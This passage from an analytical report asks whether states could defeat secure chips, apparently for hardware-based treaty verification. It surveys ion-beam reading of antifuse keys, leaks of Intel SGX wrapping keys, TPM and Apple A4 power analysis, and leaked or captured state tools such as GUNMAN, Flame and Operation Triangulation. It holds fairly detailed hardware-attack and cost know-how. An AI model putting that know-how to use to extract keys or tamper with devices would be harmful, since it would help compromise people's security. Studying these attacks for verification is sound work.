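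Zonenberg's team, at the security company IOActive, looked for the electrical effect of the break instead of the break itself. They stripped the die down to the metal contacts of the memory cells and scanned them with a weak ion beam, which deposits positive charge. The charge leaks away where the gap is broken, so those contacts look bright, while contacts with an intact gap keep the charge and look dark. An image of the contacts therefore shows the stored data.

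However, each contact serves two cells, so the picture shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1. A dark spot means that both cells hold 0, while a bright one leaves three possibilities. If the neighbouring cells are blank, the attacker can read the key directly. Otherwise, the attacker has to search through the remaining combinations or separate the pairs. The team's first attempt to separate the pairs failed. Raspberry Pi therefore wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction, but it paid the full prize.

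The team estimated that a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to prepare on test chips, then another day or two for each target chip. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) also gives costs for the older ways of reading an antifuse. Cutting out a cell and examining it in a transmission electron microscope, which can show the break, costs about $3,000 and takes a day of laboratory time per sample, so reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars. The new method needs a few thousand dollars of ion-beam time.

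A state could have paid the half million, but it might not have needed to. Fine probes can also measure the cells one by one, which is slow but much cheaper for a short key at a known location. "Virtually impossible" had meant too expensive or tedious for the expected attackers. The price then fell about a hundredfold because somebody tried a standard failure-analysis technique on a new target. This is decent evidence that a well-funded attacker can have a cheaper attack years before one is published, although it doesn't show that any state was reading antifuses before 2025.

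### Intel's fuse keys

Zonenberg and colleagues recommend that chip designers encrypt fuse data with a key built into the chip's logic. An attacker who photographs the fuses then gets only ciphertext and has to reverse-engineer a large amount of circuitry to find the key.

*Intel SGX Explained*, a 2016 analysis quoted at length in *TEE Chip Attacks*, says that each chip's root keys sit in fuses, encrypted under a "global wrapping key" in the circuitry. Intel's original SGX patents describe this arrangement. The analysis says its weakness is that every die made from the same mask, the template for printing the circuit, has the same wrapping key.

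In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted a root key for SGX. Intel (2024) answered that the key was still encrypted, and Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explained that it was useless to an attacker without the wrapping key. On 31 March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had the wrapping key too.

According to Intel (2026), Ermolov exploited old vulnerabilities, some dating from 2017, to put the chip into an unlocked state on machines that lacked the latest fixes. He didn't need an ion beam. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported that he had spent around seven years getting into the protected areas of Intel processors. The case therefore shows the importance of patience more than that of equipment.

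The exposure of the wrapping key affects only Gemini Lake and its successor Gemini Lake Refresh, two families of cheap Pentium and Celeron chips. Intel says that TDX is unaffected. The wrapping key alone isn't enough to forge an attestation, because the keys it decrypts differ between devices and an attacker still has to read them out of each one. But anyone who can photograph the fuses on these chips, or read them in the unlocked state as Ermolov did, can now decrypt the contents.

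A verifier can't assume that a partial break will stay partial. In 2024, the remaining obstacle was a single secret shared by a whole product line, and a state had at least two ways to get it: Ermolov's method, or reverse-engineering the logic under a microscope.

### How certification scores an attacker

Tarnovsky's six months and six hours illustrate a distinction that smartcard certifiers use when they score attacks. ENISA's rules separate identification, which means devising an attack and showing that it succeeds, from exploitation, which means repeating it on another device with the instructions available. In each phase the evaluator awards points for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, the number of samples and equipment. In the identification phase, the evaluator also awards points for special test samples from the manufacturer.

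Harder attacks score more points. The evaluator adds the points from the two phases, and the successful attack with the lowest total determines the chip's grade. If that total is 15 or less, the chip gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers of "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate" and 31 or more "High".

These rules don't cover server processors, but they allow a rough comparison between WireTap (the interposer attack on Intel servers) and the ion-beam attack on the RP2350. The scores below are illustrative and assume that WireTap took more than a month to devise.

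| Factor | WireTap, devising | WireTap, repeating | Ion beam, devising | Ion beam, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 3 (under a day) | 3 (under a month) | 4 (under a week) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 | 0 (public) | 0 |
| Samples | 0 (under 10) | 0 | 0 (under 10) | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 (up to €10,000) | 2 | 5 (over €200,000) | 6 |
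| Total | 11 | 7 | 13 | 14 |

WireTap scores 18, or "Basic", and the ion-beam attack scores 27, or "Moderate". Both totals depend on the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator counted only WireTap's 45 minutes on the machine and ignored the time to fit the interposer, its score would drop to 15 and the target would get no rating. The rules allow an evaluator to reconsider the top equipment category if an attacker can rent the equipment. Moving it down one category would lower the ion-beam attack's score to 23.

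Nearly all of the nine-point gap comes from equipment. Without the equipment points, the attacks score 15 and 16. For someone who already has the laboratory, reading keys out of this microcontroller's fuses is about as hard as recording memory traffic on a server. With the more expensive ion-beam equipment, an attacker doesn't need the chip to be running or to leak anything, and no software update can stop the attack.

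The scoring also suggests that access to confidential design information and test samples could help a state more than better instruments. Equipment can contribute at most 15 points over the two phases. Design information known to only a few individuals is worth 9 points, and the most closely guarded test samples are worth another 9. An intelligence service that stole both, or a government that could order the manufacturer to supply them, would remove obstacles worth 18 points.

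If the first attack reveals a master key common to all the devices, ENISA's rules give no points for exploitation, because nobody has to repeat the work. If every RP2350 had used the same key, the ion-beam attack would have scored 13 instead of 27.

Even the top grade is little evidence that a chip would withstand a state. "High" has no upper limit, so it covers both a chip that barely reaches 31 points and one that might resist attack for a decade. The most expensive equipment category starts at €200,000, which an intelligence agency can easily afford. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months and considers an evaluator unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the chip would withstand 50 engineers for three years.

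### From microcontrollers to server processors

The RP2350 is a much easier target than a server processor. Its die measures about 5.5 square millimetres, and TSMC made it on a 40-nanometre process that was already old. Tarnovsky's slides covered chips with features somewhat below 220 nanometres. *Intel SGX Explained* says that the cost of attacking a chip grows very rapidly as its components shrink, and Intel had already reached 14 nanometres when that paper was published. On the newest processes, the closest metal wires are about 24 nanometres apart, centre to centre.

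Small transistors don't protect every part of a chip equally. *Intel SGX Explained* notes that the fuses in these processors are large compared with the logic around them, which makes them relatively easy to read under a microscope. An attacker who wants a key from the fuses may not need to examine the smallest transistors, unless the designers encrypted the fuses with a key hidden among those transistors. Zonenberg and colleagues expect their technique to work on other antifuse memories, but they hadn't tried it on any other design or manufacturing process when Raspberry Pi announced the results.

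*TEE Chip Attacks* guesses that an invasive attack on an enclave would cost around $1 million, based on the price of an ion beam and a team of experts, and its author knew of no reported chip attack that would give a real figure. The survey *SoK: Hardware-supported TEEs*, quoted on the same page, found that no enclave design defends against an invasive attacker, so the obstacle is the difficulty of the work rather than a tested defence.

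These cases therefore support some claims about states better than others. The methods are published and the machines can be rented, so any state with competent engineers can repeat the attacks on the Infineon chip and the RP2350. A leading cyber power could probably extend them to a modern server processor, given the laboratories, years of work and perhaps the design documents. But none of these cases shows that anyone has done so, and a sceptic could reasonably argue that such a project would fail in moving from 40 nanometres to current processes.

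One success also doesn't provide a fast way to attack thousands of chips. At one or two days per chip, which is optimistic for a server processor, a single laboratory line would need three to seven months for 100 chips and at least 27 years for a data centre of 10,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore ask only that protective enclosures for treaty verification make tampering with many devices detectable. Destroying a chip may not matter much to a prover who wants just a few keys, because the keys still work after the chip is gone and a verifier who checks only signatures wouldn't notice that it was missing.

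## Leaked and declassified records of state hardware programmes

No public document describes a state extracting a key from a secure enclave. The closest match is a set of abstracts from the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference sponsored by the CIA, where US government researchers discussed how to defeat the security chips of the time. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked the abstracts, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

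A computer's trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts that all its other protections depend on. In 2010 that often meant a trusted platform module (TPM), the kind of chip Tarnovsky broke, and today it would include an enclave. The invitation to the seventh conference, the CIA's *TCB Jamboree 2012*, says that TPMs "pose both threats and opportunities" for intelligence agencies. The conference's stated purpose was to discuss how developers could apply the research straight away, so the CIA wanted working tools.

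### Power analysis of TPMs

In March 2010 an unnamed speaker presented attacks on TPMs from five manufacturers. The attacks used power analysis, which works because a chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it is processing. The attacker records the consumption, or the electromagnetic signals it causes, while the chip uses its secret key. Each recording is called a trace, and an attacker usually needs many of them because the signal is faint and averaging reduces the noise.

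According to the talk's abstract, published by The Intercept as *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015), the speaker had mostly used publicly known attacks but would also present an "entirely new unpublished attack" that recovered a private key from a single trace.

The target of the new attack was a common shortcut in RSA, a widely used signature scheme. An RSA signature on a message $m$ is $s = m^d \bmod N$, where $d$ is the private key and $N$ is a public number, the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. To save time, many chips calculate $s_p = m^d \bmod p$ and $s_q = m^d \bmod q$ separately and combine them using the Chinese remainder theorem:

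$$s = s_q + q\,\bigl[q^{-1}(s_p - s_q) \bmod p\bigr].$$

This is roughly four times faster, but the chip has to handle $p$ and $q$ directly. Anyone who learns one of them can divide $N$ by it to get the other, then calculate $d$.

The abstract doesn't explain how the attack worked. Designers often defend against power analysis by mixing fresh random numbers into each calculation, which stops an attacker from combining many traces. If the claim was accurate, the attack needed only one trace, so this defence may not have stopped it.

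The speaker also described how to use a TPM's stolen private key. A TPM can withhold a disk's encryption key unless measurements of the start-up software match expected values. With the private key, the researchers could change those expected values. In their case study, BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, did not detect altered start-up firmware. Forging an enclave's attestation has much the same effect, because altered software still passes the check.

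The secret work wasn't obviously far ahead of public knowledge. Academics had published power analysis attacks in the 1990s, and Tarnovsky's invasive attack on a TPM had been in the news five weeks earlier. The Associated Press' *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (2010) quoted another hardware hacker who called Tarnovsky's attack a huge advance. Peter Biddle, who had led the BitLocker team, said in Motherboard's *It's Not Just Apple* that his team had successfully tried power analysis about ten years before the leak. But Kenneth Ray, BitLocker's former architect, told Motherboard that nobody had previously claimed to extract keys from a TPM this way.

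Similar public results came much later. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, recovered signing keys from two kinds of TPM by measuring how long each signature took. Recovering the key from Intel's took under two minutes and about 1,300 signatures. In May 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, recorded a physical attack that extracts a key from Nuvoton TPMs. Korkikian, in *Practical Side-Channel Key Extraction From a TPM*, demonstrates such an attack using power analysis and about $2,000 of equipment.

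The abstract of the 2010 Jamboree talk is the most direct documentary evidence that a state had an unpublished attack on security chips then in use. But it is a speaker's advertisement for their own talk, and nobody outside government has been able to check it. The 16 years between the talk and the Nuvoton entry don't measure the CIA's lead, because the later attack recovers a different kind of key from newer chips.

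Schneier pointed out in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?* (2015) that power analysis works only while the chip is running with the key inside, so it wouldn't help an agency that seized a laptop after its owner switched it off. This limitation would hardly matter to a treaty party, which could run its own chips for as long as it liked.

### Apple's A4 chip

Two talks in March 2011 covered the A4, the processor in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. Every A4 contained the same secret key, which decrypted Apple's start-up software. Anyone with the key could search that software for flaws affecting the whole product line. The Intercept attributes the Apple research to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

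According to *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, researchers had set up a working iPhone 4 to study the signals it gave off during encryption. They would report on "the progress we've made in attempting to extract" the key.

The other team wanted to take the chip apart, as Zonenberg's team later did with the RP2350. *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor* describes an early stage, when the researchers were still looking for where Apple stored the key. They were comparing the chip with known Samsung products, because commercial reverse-engineering reports had concluded that Samsung made the A4. So a US government laboratory apparently had no access to the design of an American company's chip, at least for this project.

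Both abstracts describe what the key would make possible "if successful", and The Intercept says the documents don't show how well the attacks on Apple's encryption worked. The following year's talk, Sandia National Laboratories' *Apple A4/A5 Application Processors Analysis*, has no abstract, only an invitation to contact someone for more information. Sandia may have made a breakthrough too sensitive to describe, or the speaker may not have written an abstract in time.

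Ten years later, four researchers at Ruhr University Bochum attacked the same chip and described the attack in *Let's Take it Offline* (Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues, 2021). They call it the first publicly reported attack of this type on an iPhone. A known flaw in the phone's permanent start-up code let them send any data to the encryption engine while they recorded its signals.

They then worked out the key in small pieces. For each possible value of a piece, an attacker predicts the chip's power consumption and checks how well the prediction correlates with the traces. A 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values, but an attacker who can test one byte at a time has only $32 \times 256 = 8{,}192$ guesses to check. The number of traces needed grows roughly as $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation for the correct guess, so a correlation ten times weaker requires about a hundred times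 as many traces. The Bochum team could collect hundreds of millions of traces, and recovered the key in three weeks.

This was the individual phone's key, not the one shared by all A4 chips. But the same engine uses both keys, and Lisovets and colleagues think the CIA's attack was probably very similar. Since four academics could extract one key, Sandia may well have succeeded too. Its success wouldn't establish a ten-year lead, because the academics may not have tried earlier.

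Both 2011 abstracts also state that US agencies relied on "a very small number of security flaws, many of which are public" to get into Apple's devices, and that Apple kept fixing them. This is evidence against a large secret stock of attacks, although the researchers had an incentive to stress the shortage because they were promoting a way around it.

### Staff and money

Another leaked document gives the budget of a separate signals-intelligence project, Analysis of Target Systems. According to The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015), the project received $39.4 million in 2011 and $35.1 million in 2012, and requested $34.3 million for 2013. It had more than 200 staff, ran laboratories to reverse-engineer hardware, and paid national laboratories and contractors for further work.

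One of the project's goals for 2013 was to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products. Even if it had done nothing else, it would have had about four person-years and $700,000 per product, comparable to the resources of a good university project. It also had to deal with network protocols, software and passwords, so the actual amount per product was probably much smaller. The document is a budget request and doesn't record how many of the 50 products the project later defeated.

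### The typewriters in Moscow

A state that can't break a protected chip may be able to tamper with the machine around it. From 1976, Soviet intelligence put hardware implants in IBM electric typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The Americans found the first one in July 1984 and eventually found 16 in all. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) is an official NSA history of the investigation, Project GUNMAN.

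These typewriters printed with a ball that turned and tilted to bring the right character to the paper. The Soviets fitted magnets to the metal arms that controlled the ball. Sensors inside a metal bar detected the arms' movements and turned each keystroke into a four-bit code. The implant stored eight codes at a time and sent them by radio in a short burst. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some characters had to share a code, and the Soviets presumably recovered the text by working out which characters were most likely.

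The designers evidently knew how the Americans searched for bugs. The implants transmitted in the same frequency band as local television stations, and the Soviets could switch them off remotely during an inspection. In 1978 a technician examined the embassy's typewriters but x-rayed only the parts connected to the power supply, and the bugs at that time ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that year but never worked out what it was for.

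The Americans eventually found the bugs because an ally had discovered one in its own embassy's equipment and warned them. The Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France. The NSA replaced equipment throughout the embassy and shipped about 11 tons of the old equipment home, where about 25 people searched it. The technician who spotted the first bug in an x-ray said he had been lucky.

This is strong evidence, since the NSA had the devices and took them apart. The account is the agency's own, so it may flatter the investigators, but the embarrassing parts, such as the failed inspection, are probably reliable. The damage is harder to judge, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and the FBI couldn't establish who had used the typewriters.

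The implants contained a type of memory circuit that NSA engineers had never seen. Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director when the bugs were found, admitted in 1986 that Americans tended to assume they were ahead of the Soviet Union in technical matters. A country's commercial electronics industry can therefore be a poor guide to what its intelligence services can build.

### The NSA's catalogue and intercepted deliveries

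In December 2013 Der Spiegel revealed a catalogue of the NSA's spying equipment, with prices. *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013) described devices and software from a division called ANT, and the magazine published 49 pages dating from 2008 and 2009. One product looked like an ordinary USB plug but contained a radio, so it could communicate with a computer that had no internet connection. According to The Daily Dot, a pack of 50 cost over $1 million, or more than $20,000 per plug. Some items cost as much as $250,000, according to iTnews' *Cisco, Juniper, Huawei devices on NSA's hacked list*.

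These seem to be prices for finished items, so we can't tell from them how much the NSA spent on development. They are also a poor guide to the lowest cost of building such devices. In 2014 hobbyists led by the engineer Michael Ossmann began building their own versions of catalogue items from inexpensive parts, which suggests that knowing a device exists makes it much easier to build.

The catalogue is probably genuine. In 2016 an anonymous group leaked NSA hacking tools, some with names that appear in it. The products had been on offer for about five years before the public learned of them. According to Der Spiegel's *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, the published pages were out of date and very likely far from complete. They list ways to spy on a computer or phone, not tools for reading keys out of a secure chip, but they cover only one division of one agency.

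Installing an implant in someone else's machine often requires interdiction, which means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes the procedure. Staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location and installed "beacon implants", which contact the agency once the equipment is running. They then repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the customer.

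The public learned of the interceptions in May 2014, four years after the article, and saw photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a fuller version of the document, which contains one of the few clear records of success. It reports that a beacon called back several months after the NSA installed it and gave the agency access to the network. *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13*, an NSA briefing from April 2013 published by The Intercept, describes a joint team overseas intercepting a shipment connected with a classified internet telephone network.

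An agency's internal accounts of its own operations are some of the best evidence that interdiction happened, but they leave out the technical details. Cisco's review, *Customer Recommendations*, found no information about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked.

### Crypto AG

In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. NSA experts helped design machines with output that looked random to customers but that the NSA could decipher. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

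The story came out in February 2020 in Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century*, published by The Washington Post in collaboration with German and Swiss broadcasters. The journalists had obtained a classified CIA history and a German account compiled from the recollections of people involved. They published only extracts, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts later that year.

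The owners stayed hidden from the public for 50 years, but some people suspected the tampering. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. Many governments kept buying them, but the Soviet Union and China never bought any because they distrusted the company's Western connections. A treaty partner would presumably be just as wary of an American enclave.

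A state can also steal a manufacturer's keys, which costs less than buying the manufacturer. The Intercept reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, to steal encryption keys in bulk. Gemalto concluded that the agencies had probably attacked it but denied a massive theft of keys. With keys stolen from a company that certifies enclaves, a state could avoid having to open chips. The evidence that a chip company cooperated is weaker. In Computer Weekly's *New revelations from the Snowden archive surface*, Jacob Appelbaum says that the Snowden files list the American supplier Cavium as "SIGINT enabled", but the file itself has not been published.

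### Israel's exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation.

Israel had supplied the pagers itself, through front companies and under the brand of a real Taiwanese manufacturer. Reuters (2024), in *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah*, reported that each battery contained a thin sheet of plastic explosive between two cells, with a detonator that had no metal parts. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport-style scanners when they arrived in February and found nothing, so the explosives went undetected for about seven months. The walkie-talkies went undetected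 for far longer. Former Israeli agents told the American television programme 60 Minutes that Hezbollah had started buying them about ten years before the attack.

Nobody disputes that the pagers had been tampered with, because they exploded in public. The details of how Israel built and sold them are less certain, since many come from unnamed officials or from former agents with reason to make the operation sound impressive. The operation provides little evidence about states' ability to break chips, but it shows that a state could manufacture thousands of altered devices that passed the buyer's inspection.

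### Bloomberg and Supermicro

The case most like an attack on a data centre has the weakest evidence. In *The Big Hack* (Bloomberg Businessweek, October 2018), Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that Chinese military agents had planted tiny chips on server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The chips had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The journalists cited 17 sources, nearly all anonymous.

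Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said he could find nothing to support the report and asked anyone with first-hand knowledge to come forward. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware expert whom the article quoted by name, said he was uncomfortable with how closely the attack it described resembled hypothetical examples he had given the reporters. Investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware.

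Bloomberg stood by its story about Supermicro and published a longer one in 2021, which the company also rejected. The denials aren't conclusive, because officials might have reasons to conceal a counterintelligence investigation, and a company can't easily prove that none of its boards ever contained an extra chip. But if the report was right, many boards should have contained one, and nobody has publicly produced an example, whereas the public evidence for GUNMAN includes x-rays and a museum exhibit.

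The attack was certainly possible. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, demonstrated a small implant on a Supermicro board a few months after the first article. US agencies had worried about the risk for years. In a classified 2011 strategy quoted by The Intercept, the Pentagon warned that dependence on foreign factories gave adversaries "broad opportunities" to tamper with American equipment. The attack's feasibility and the official concern make the story easier to believe, but both would have existed even if China had never planted a chip.

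### An old and mostly American record

The Jamboree abstracts date from 2010 to 2012, several years before Intel released the first processors with SGX. Since then, chips have become harder to examine, and public techniques have improved a great deal. The agencies may have kept pace or moved on to easier targets, but it is impossible to tell which from records that old.

These records also describe plans more often than results. An agency has to describe its aims and staffing to get a budget, and a researcher has to describe a project to attract an audience. Details of a working attack need to reach fewer people and be kept more secret. The shortage of documented successes is therefore weak evidence of failure, but it would be a mistake to count every ambition in these documents as a capability.

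Most of the documents are American because Snowden worked for the NSA. No comparable leak has exposed Chinese or Russian work on secure chips. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that if US-funded researchers could find flaws in Apple's products, Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers probably could too. That is a reasonable inference for countries with strong engineers and well-funded intelligence services, but it is based on American capability. The best direct evidence of Moscow's hardware skill in these records is a set of bugged typewriters from the Cold War.

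Ordinary inspection exposed few of these operations. The Americans needed a warning from an ally to find the typewriter bugs, journalists and leakers revealed the NSA's implants and the ownership of Crypto AG, and the explosives in the pagers became known when Israel detonated them. Governments may have found many other devices and kept the discoveries secret, so the public cases probably make inspection look less effective than it is. But some of the failed inspections were serious attempts, and a treaty verifier searching for a hidden interposer would face the same problem.

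Most of these operations, including interdiction, rigged products and bugged typewriters, were also ways to get inside somebody else's equipment. A treaty prover already has the equipment and needs the key inside the chip, which makes the Jamboree research a much closer precedent than the more famous implants. Agencies that could intercept a delivery or steal a supplier's keys had less reason to spend years on the chip itself, so they might attempt more than they have in the past if a treaty made that chip the main obstacle.

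## State tools found in use and the length of secret leads

Leaked documents mostly describe what an agency hoped to build. A tool found running on a victim's machine is better evidence, because it evidently worked and investigators can take it apart. Comparing it with the research published at the time also gives some idea of how far ahead its makers were.

None of the captured tools made public so far attacks an enclave. But three found since 2012 used techniques that outside experts hadn't seen in an attack before. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, helped uncover all three. Many of its customers are likely targets of Western intelligence, so its discoveries reveal more about American tools than about Chinese or Russian ones.

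### The Equation Group's hard drives

A hard drive has its own small processor, which runs the manufacturer's firmware. In February 2015 Kaspersky reported that attackers it named the Equation Group could replace this firmware on about a dozen families of drives, including models from Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. The replacement survived when the owner erased the disk and reinstalled the operating system, and it could keep a hidden storage area for stolen data. Most drives have a command for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so the owner could hardly check whether the firmware had been replaced.

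Kaspersky found versions of the tool from 2010 and 2013. The NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published lists an implant of the same kind, called IRATEMONK, on a page from 2008. The technique had therefore probably been available for about seven years when Kaspersky described it.

Outsiders were less than seven years behind, though. In 2013 the Dutch hacker Jeroen Domburg demonstrated altered firmware on one of his own drives, and academics led by Jonas Zaddach built a hidden back door into another drive. Zaddach's team judged that moderately funded criminals could do the same. But no outsider had shown a tool that covered so many models. An attacker without the manufacturer's source code has to reverse-engineer each family of drives separately. An agency has to cover many families because it can't choose which drive its target owns.

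Kaspersky did not name a country, but it pointed out that the Equation Group had used two of the same zero-days as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, before Stuxnet did. A former NSA employee told Reuters that Kaspersky's analysis was correct, and the NSA tools leaked in 2016 shared an unusual piece of encryption code with the Equation Group's. Together with the catalogue, this evidence makes the attribution to the NSA about as firm as it can be without an admission.

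### Flame's forged certificate

In May 2012 Kaspersky, a university laboratory in Budapest and Iran's computer emergency team announced the discovery of Flame, a large spying program found mainly in the Middle East. Flame spread through local networks by impersonating Windows Update, and it needed a certificate with Microsoft's signature to do so.

The issuer of a certificate signs its hash and not its full text, so if two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other. Flame's makers got one of Microsoft's licensing servers to sign an innocuous certificate, then attached the signature to a certificate of their own that could approve software. The server still used MD5, an old hash function with known weaknesses. An attacker starts with two different texts, $P$ and $P'$, and looks for endings $S$ and $S'$ such that

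$$\mathrm{MD5}(P \,\|\, S) = \mathrm{MD5}(P' \,\|\, S').$$

MD5 produces a 128-bit hash, so finding a collision (two inputs with the same hash) by blind search would take about $2^{64}$ attempts. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a much faster method, called a chosen-prefix collision. In December 2008 they and several colleagues used it to create a fake certificate authority, running the computation on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

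Stevens examined Flame's certificate in June 2012. He had only the forged half of the pair, but he could tell from traces the collision had left in it that Flame's makers had used a chosen-prefix attack unlike any published one. The certificate dates from February 2010, so they may have used it for 27 months before anyone noticed.

Flame's forgery method was new, but researchers had publicly demonstrated a similar forgery about 14 months before the date on Flame's certificate. Flame's makers may have started before that demonstration, or they may have developed their own variant after seeing it. Flame is therefore good evidence that a state employed first-rate cryptanalysts, but it does little to show that the state had a long lead over public research.

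Kaspersky found that Flame shared code with an early version of Stuxnet. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame together. The attribution is fairly strong, but it rests partly on anonymous sources, and neither government has confirmed it.

### Operation Triangulation

In mid-2023, Kaspersky revealed that attackers had compromised the iPhones of dozens of its senior employees using messages that required no click, according to SecurityWeek. Fixed Intel dates the start of the campaign to 2019, which would mean it ran for about four years before it was discovered.

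Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) published the details that December. The attack used four zero-days in sequence to take over the phone. On recent iPhones, a hardware protection prevents even an attacker who can write to the operating system's memory from altering its most sensitive parts. The attackers bypassed it using another feature of the same chip. When they wrote the data, its destination and a short check code to certain hardware registers, the chip copied the data directly into the protected memory.

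Apple's own software doesn't seem to use those registers. Larin found no mention of them in the firmware, the available source code or the files that list each device's registers. He also monitored a Mac whose chip has the same feature and didn't see them used. The check code depended on a table of numbers that he couldn't find in a large collection of other programs. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the check code as an error-correcting code, which makes the feature look like ordinary engineering that Apple left undocumented.

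Larin and colleagues don't know how the attackers learned of the feature. They think Apple may have revealed it by mistake in a release and then removed it. The attackers might also have stolen internal documents, had help from an insider or found it through patient experimentation. Of the three captured tools, this one is the most relevant to enclaves, because the attackers used an undocumented part of the chip to defeat a protection built into the same chip, without having to open a phone.

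The attackers' code covers five generations of Apple chips. The newest went on sale in September 2022, so at least the work on that generation was probably less than a year old at discovery. The campaign's four-year length therefore doesn't show how long the attackers knew about the registers.

The attribution to the NSA is weak. Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the NSA on the day Kaspersky announced the attack and claimed that Apple had helped, but offered no technical evidence. Apple denied the claim, and Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to anyone.

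In March 2026, Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones through 23 vulnerabilities. Kaspersky (2026) concluded that it was an updated version of the Triangulation framework and that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both. According to sechub.in's *Coruna*, Google first found a surveillance vendor's customer using the kit. Other attackers later used it in Ukraine, and criminals used it in China. A company may therefore have built the original tool and sold it, in which case a state could buy the capability without having the skill to build it. Two of the kit's exploits are newer than Kaspersky's 2023 disclosure of Triangulation, so the author kept working after the exposure.

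### Leads with two known dates

A captured tool shows when outsiders learned of a technique, but rarely when a state first had it. Measuring a secret lead requires both dates. Both are known for a few discoveries, mostly in cryptography, because someone eventually released or leaked the records.

| Discovery | First known in secret | First shown in public | Lead | Secret date revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
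| Electromagnetic emissions reveal text | Bell Labs, 1943 | Van Eck, 1985 | 42 years | 2007 |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years | 1997 |
| The RSA method | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years | Early 1990s |
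| A flaw in the first SHA hash function | NSA, by 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | At least 3 years | 1995 |
| Implants in hard-drive firmware | NSA, by 2008 | Domburg; Zaddach's team, 2013 | At least 5 years | 2013 |

The longest lead began in 1943, when an engineer at Bell Labs happened to notice that an oscilloscope across the room jumped whenever a teleprinter encryption machine moved a step. According to an NSA history released in 2007, the company's engineers, working from a building about 80 feet away, then recorded the signals and recovered roughly three-quarters of the text. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed publicly that he could reproduce a computer screen's picture from a distance, using a television set and some cheap parts.

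The figure of 42 years is generous, because hints had appeared in public before van Eck, and he spied on screens instead of teleprinters. Nor did the US government make full use of its lead. The same NSA history relates that interest lapsed after the war and that the CIA rediscovered the effect in 1951. (The power analysis of the Jamboree documents is a later relative of this technique.)

At GCHQ, James Ellis argued in 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. He couldn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It turns a message $m$ into

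$$c = m^N \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows $N$ can encrypt, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt. RSA is the same idea with a freer choice of exponent. As far as the public record shows, GCHQ never put the discovery into service before academics published it, so this was a lead in knowledge that gave Britain little practical advantage.

GCHQ took almost four years to get from the idea to a working method. Academics needed about five months after Diffie and Hellman published the idea, because anyone who read their paper could try. One comparison doesn't prove much, but it illustrates how secrecy can slow a programme by limiting the number of people who can work on a problem.

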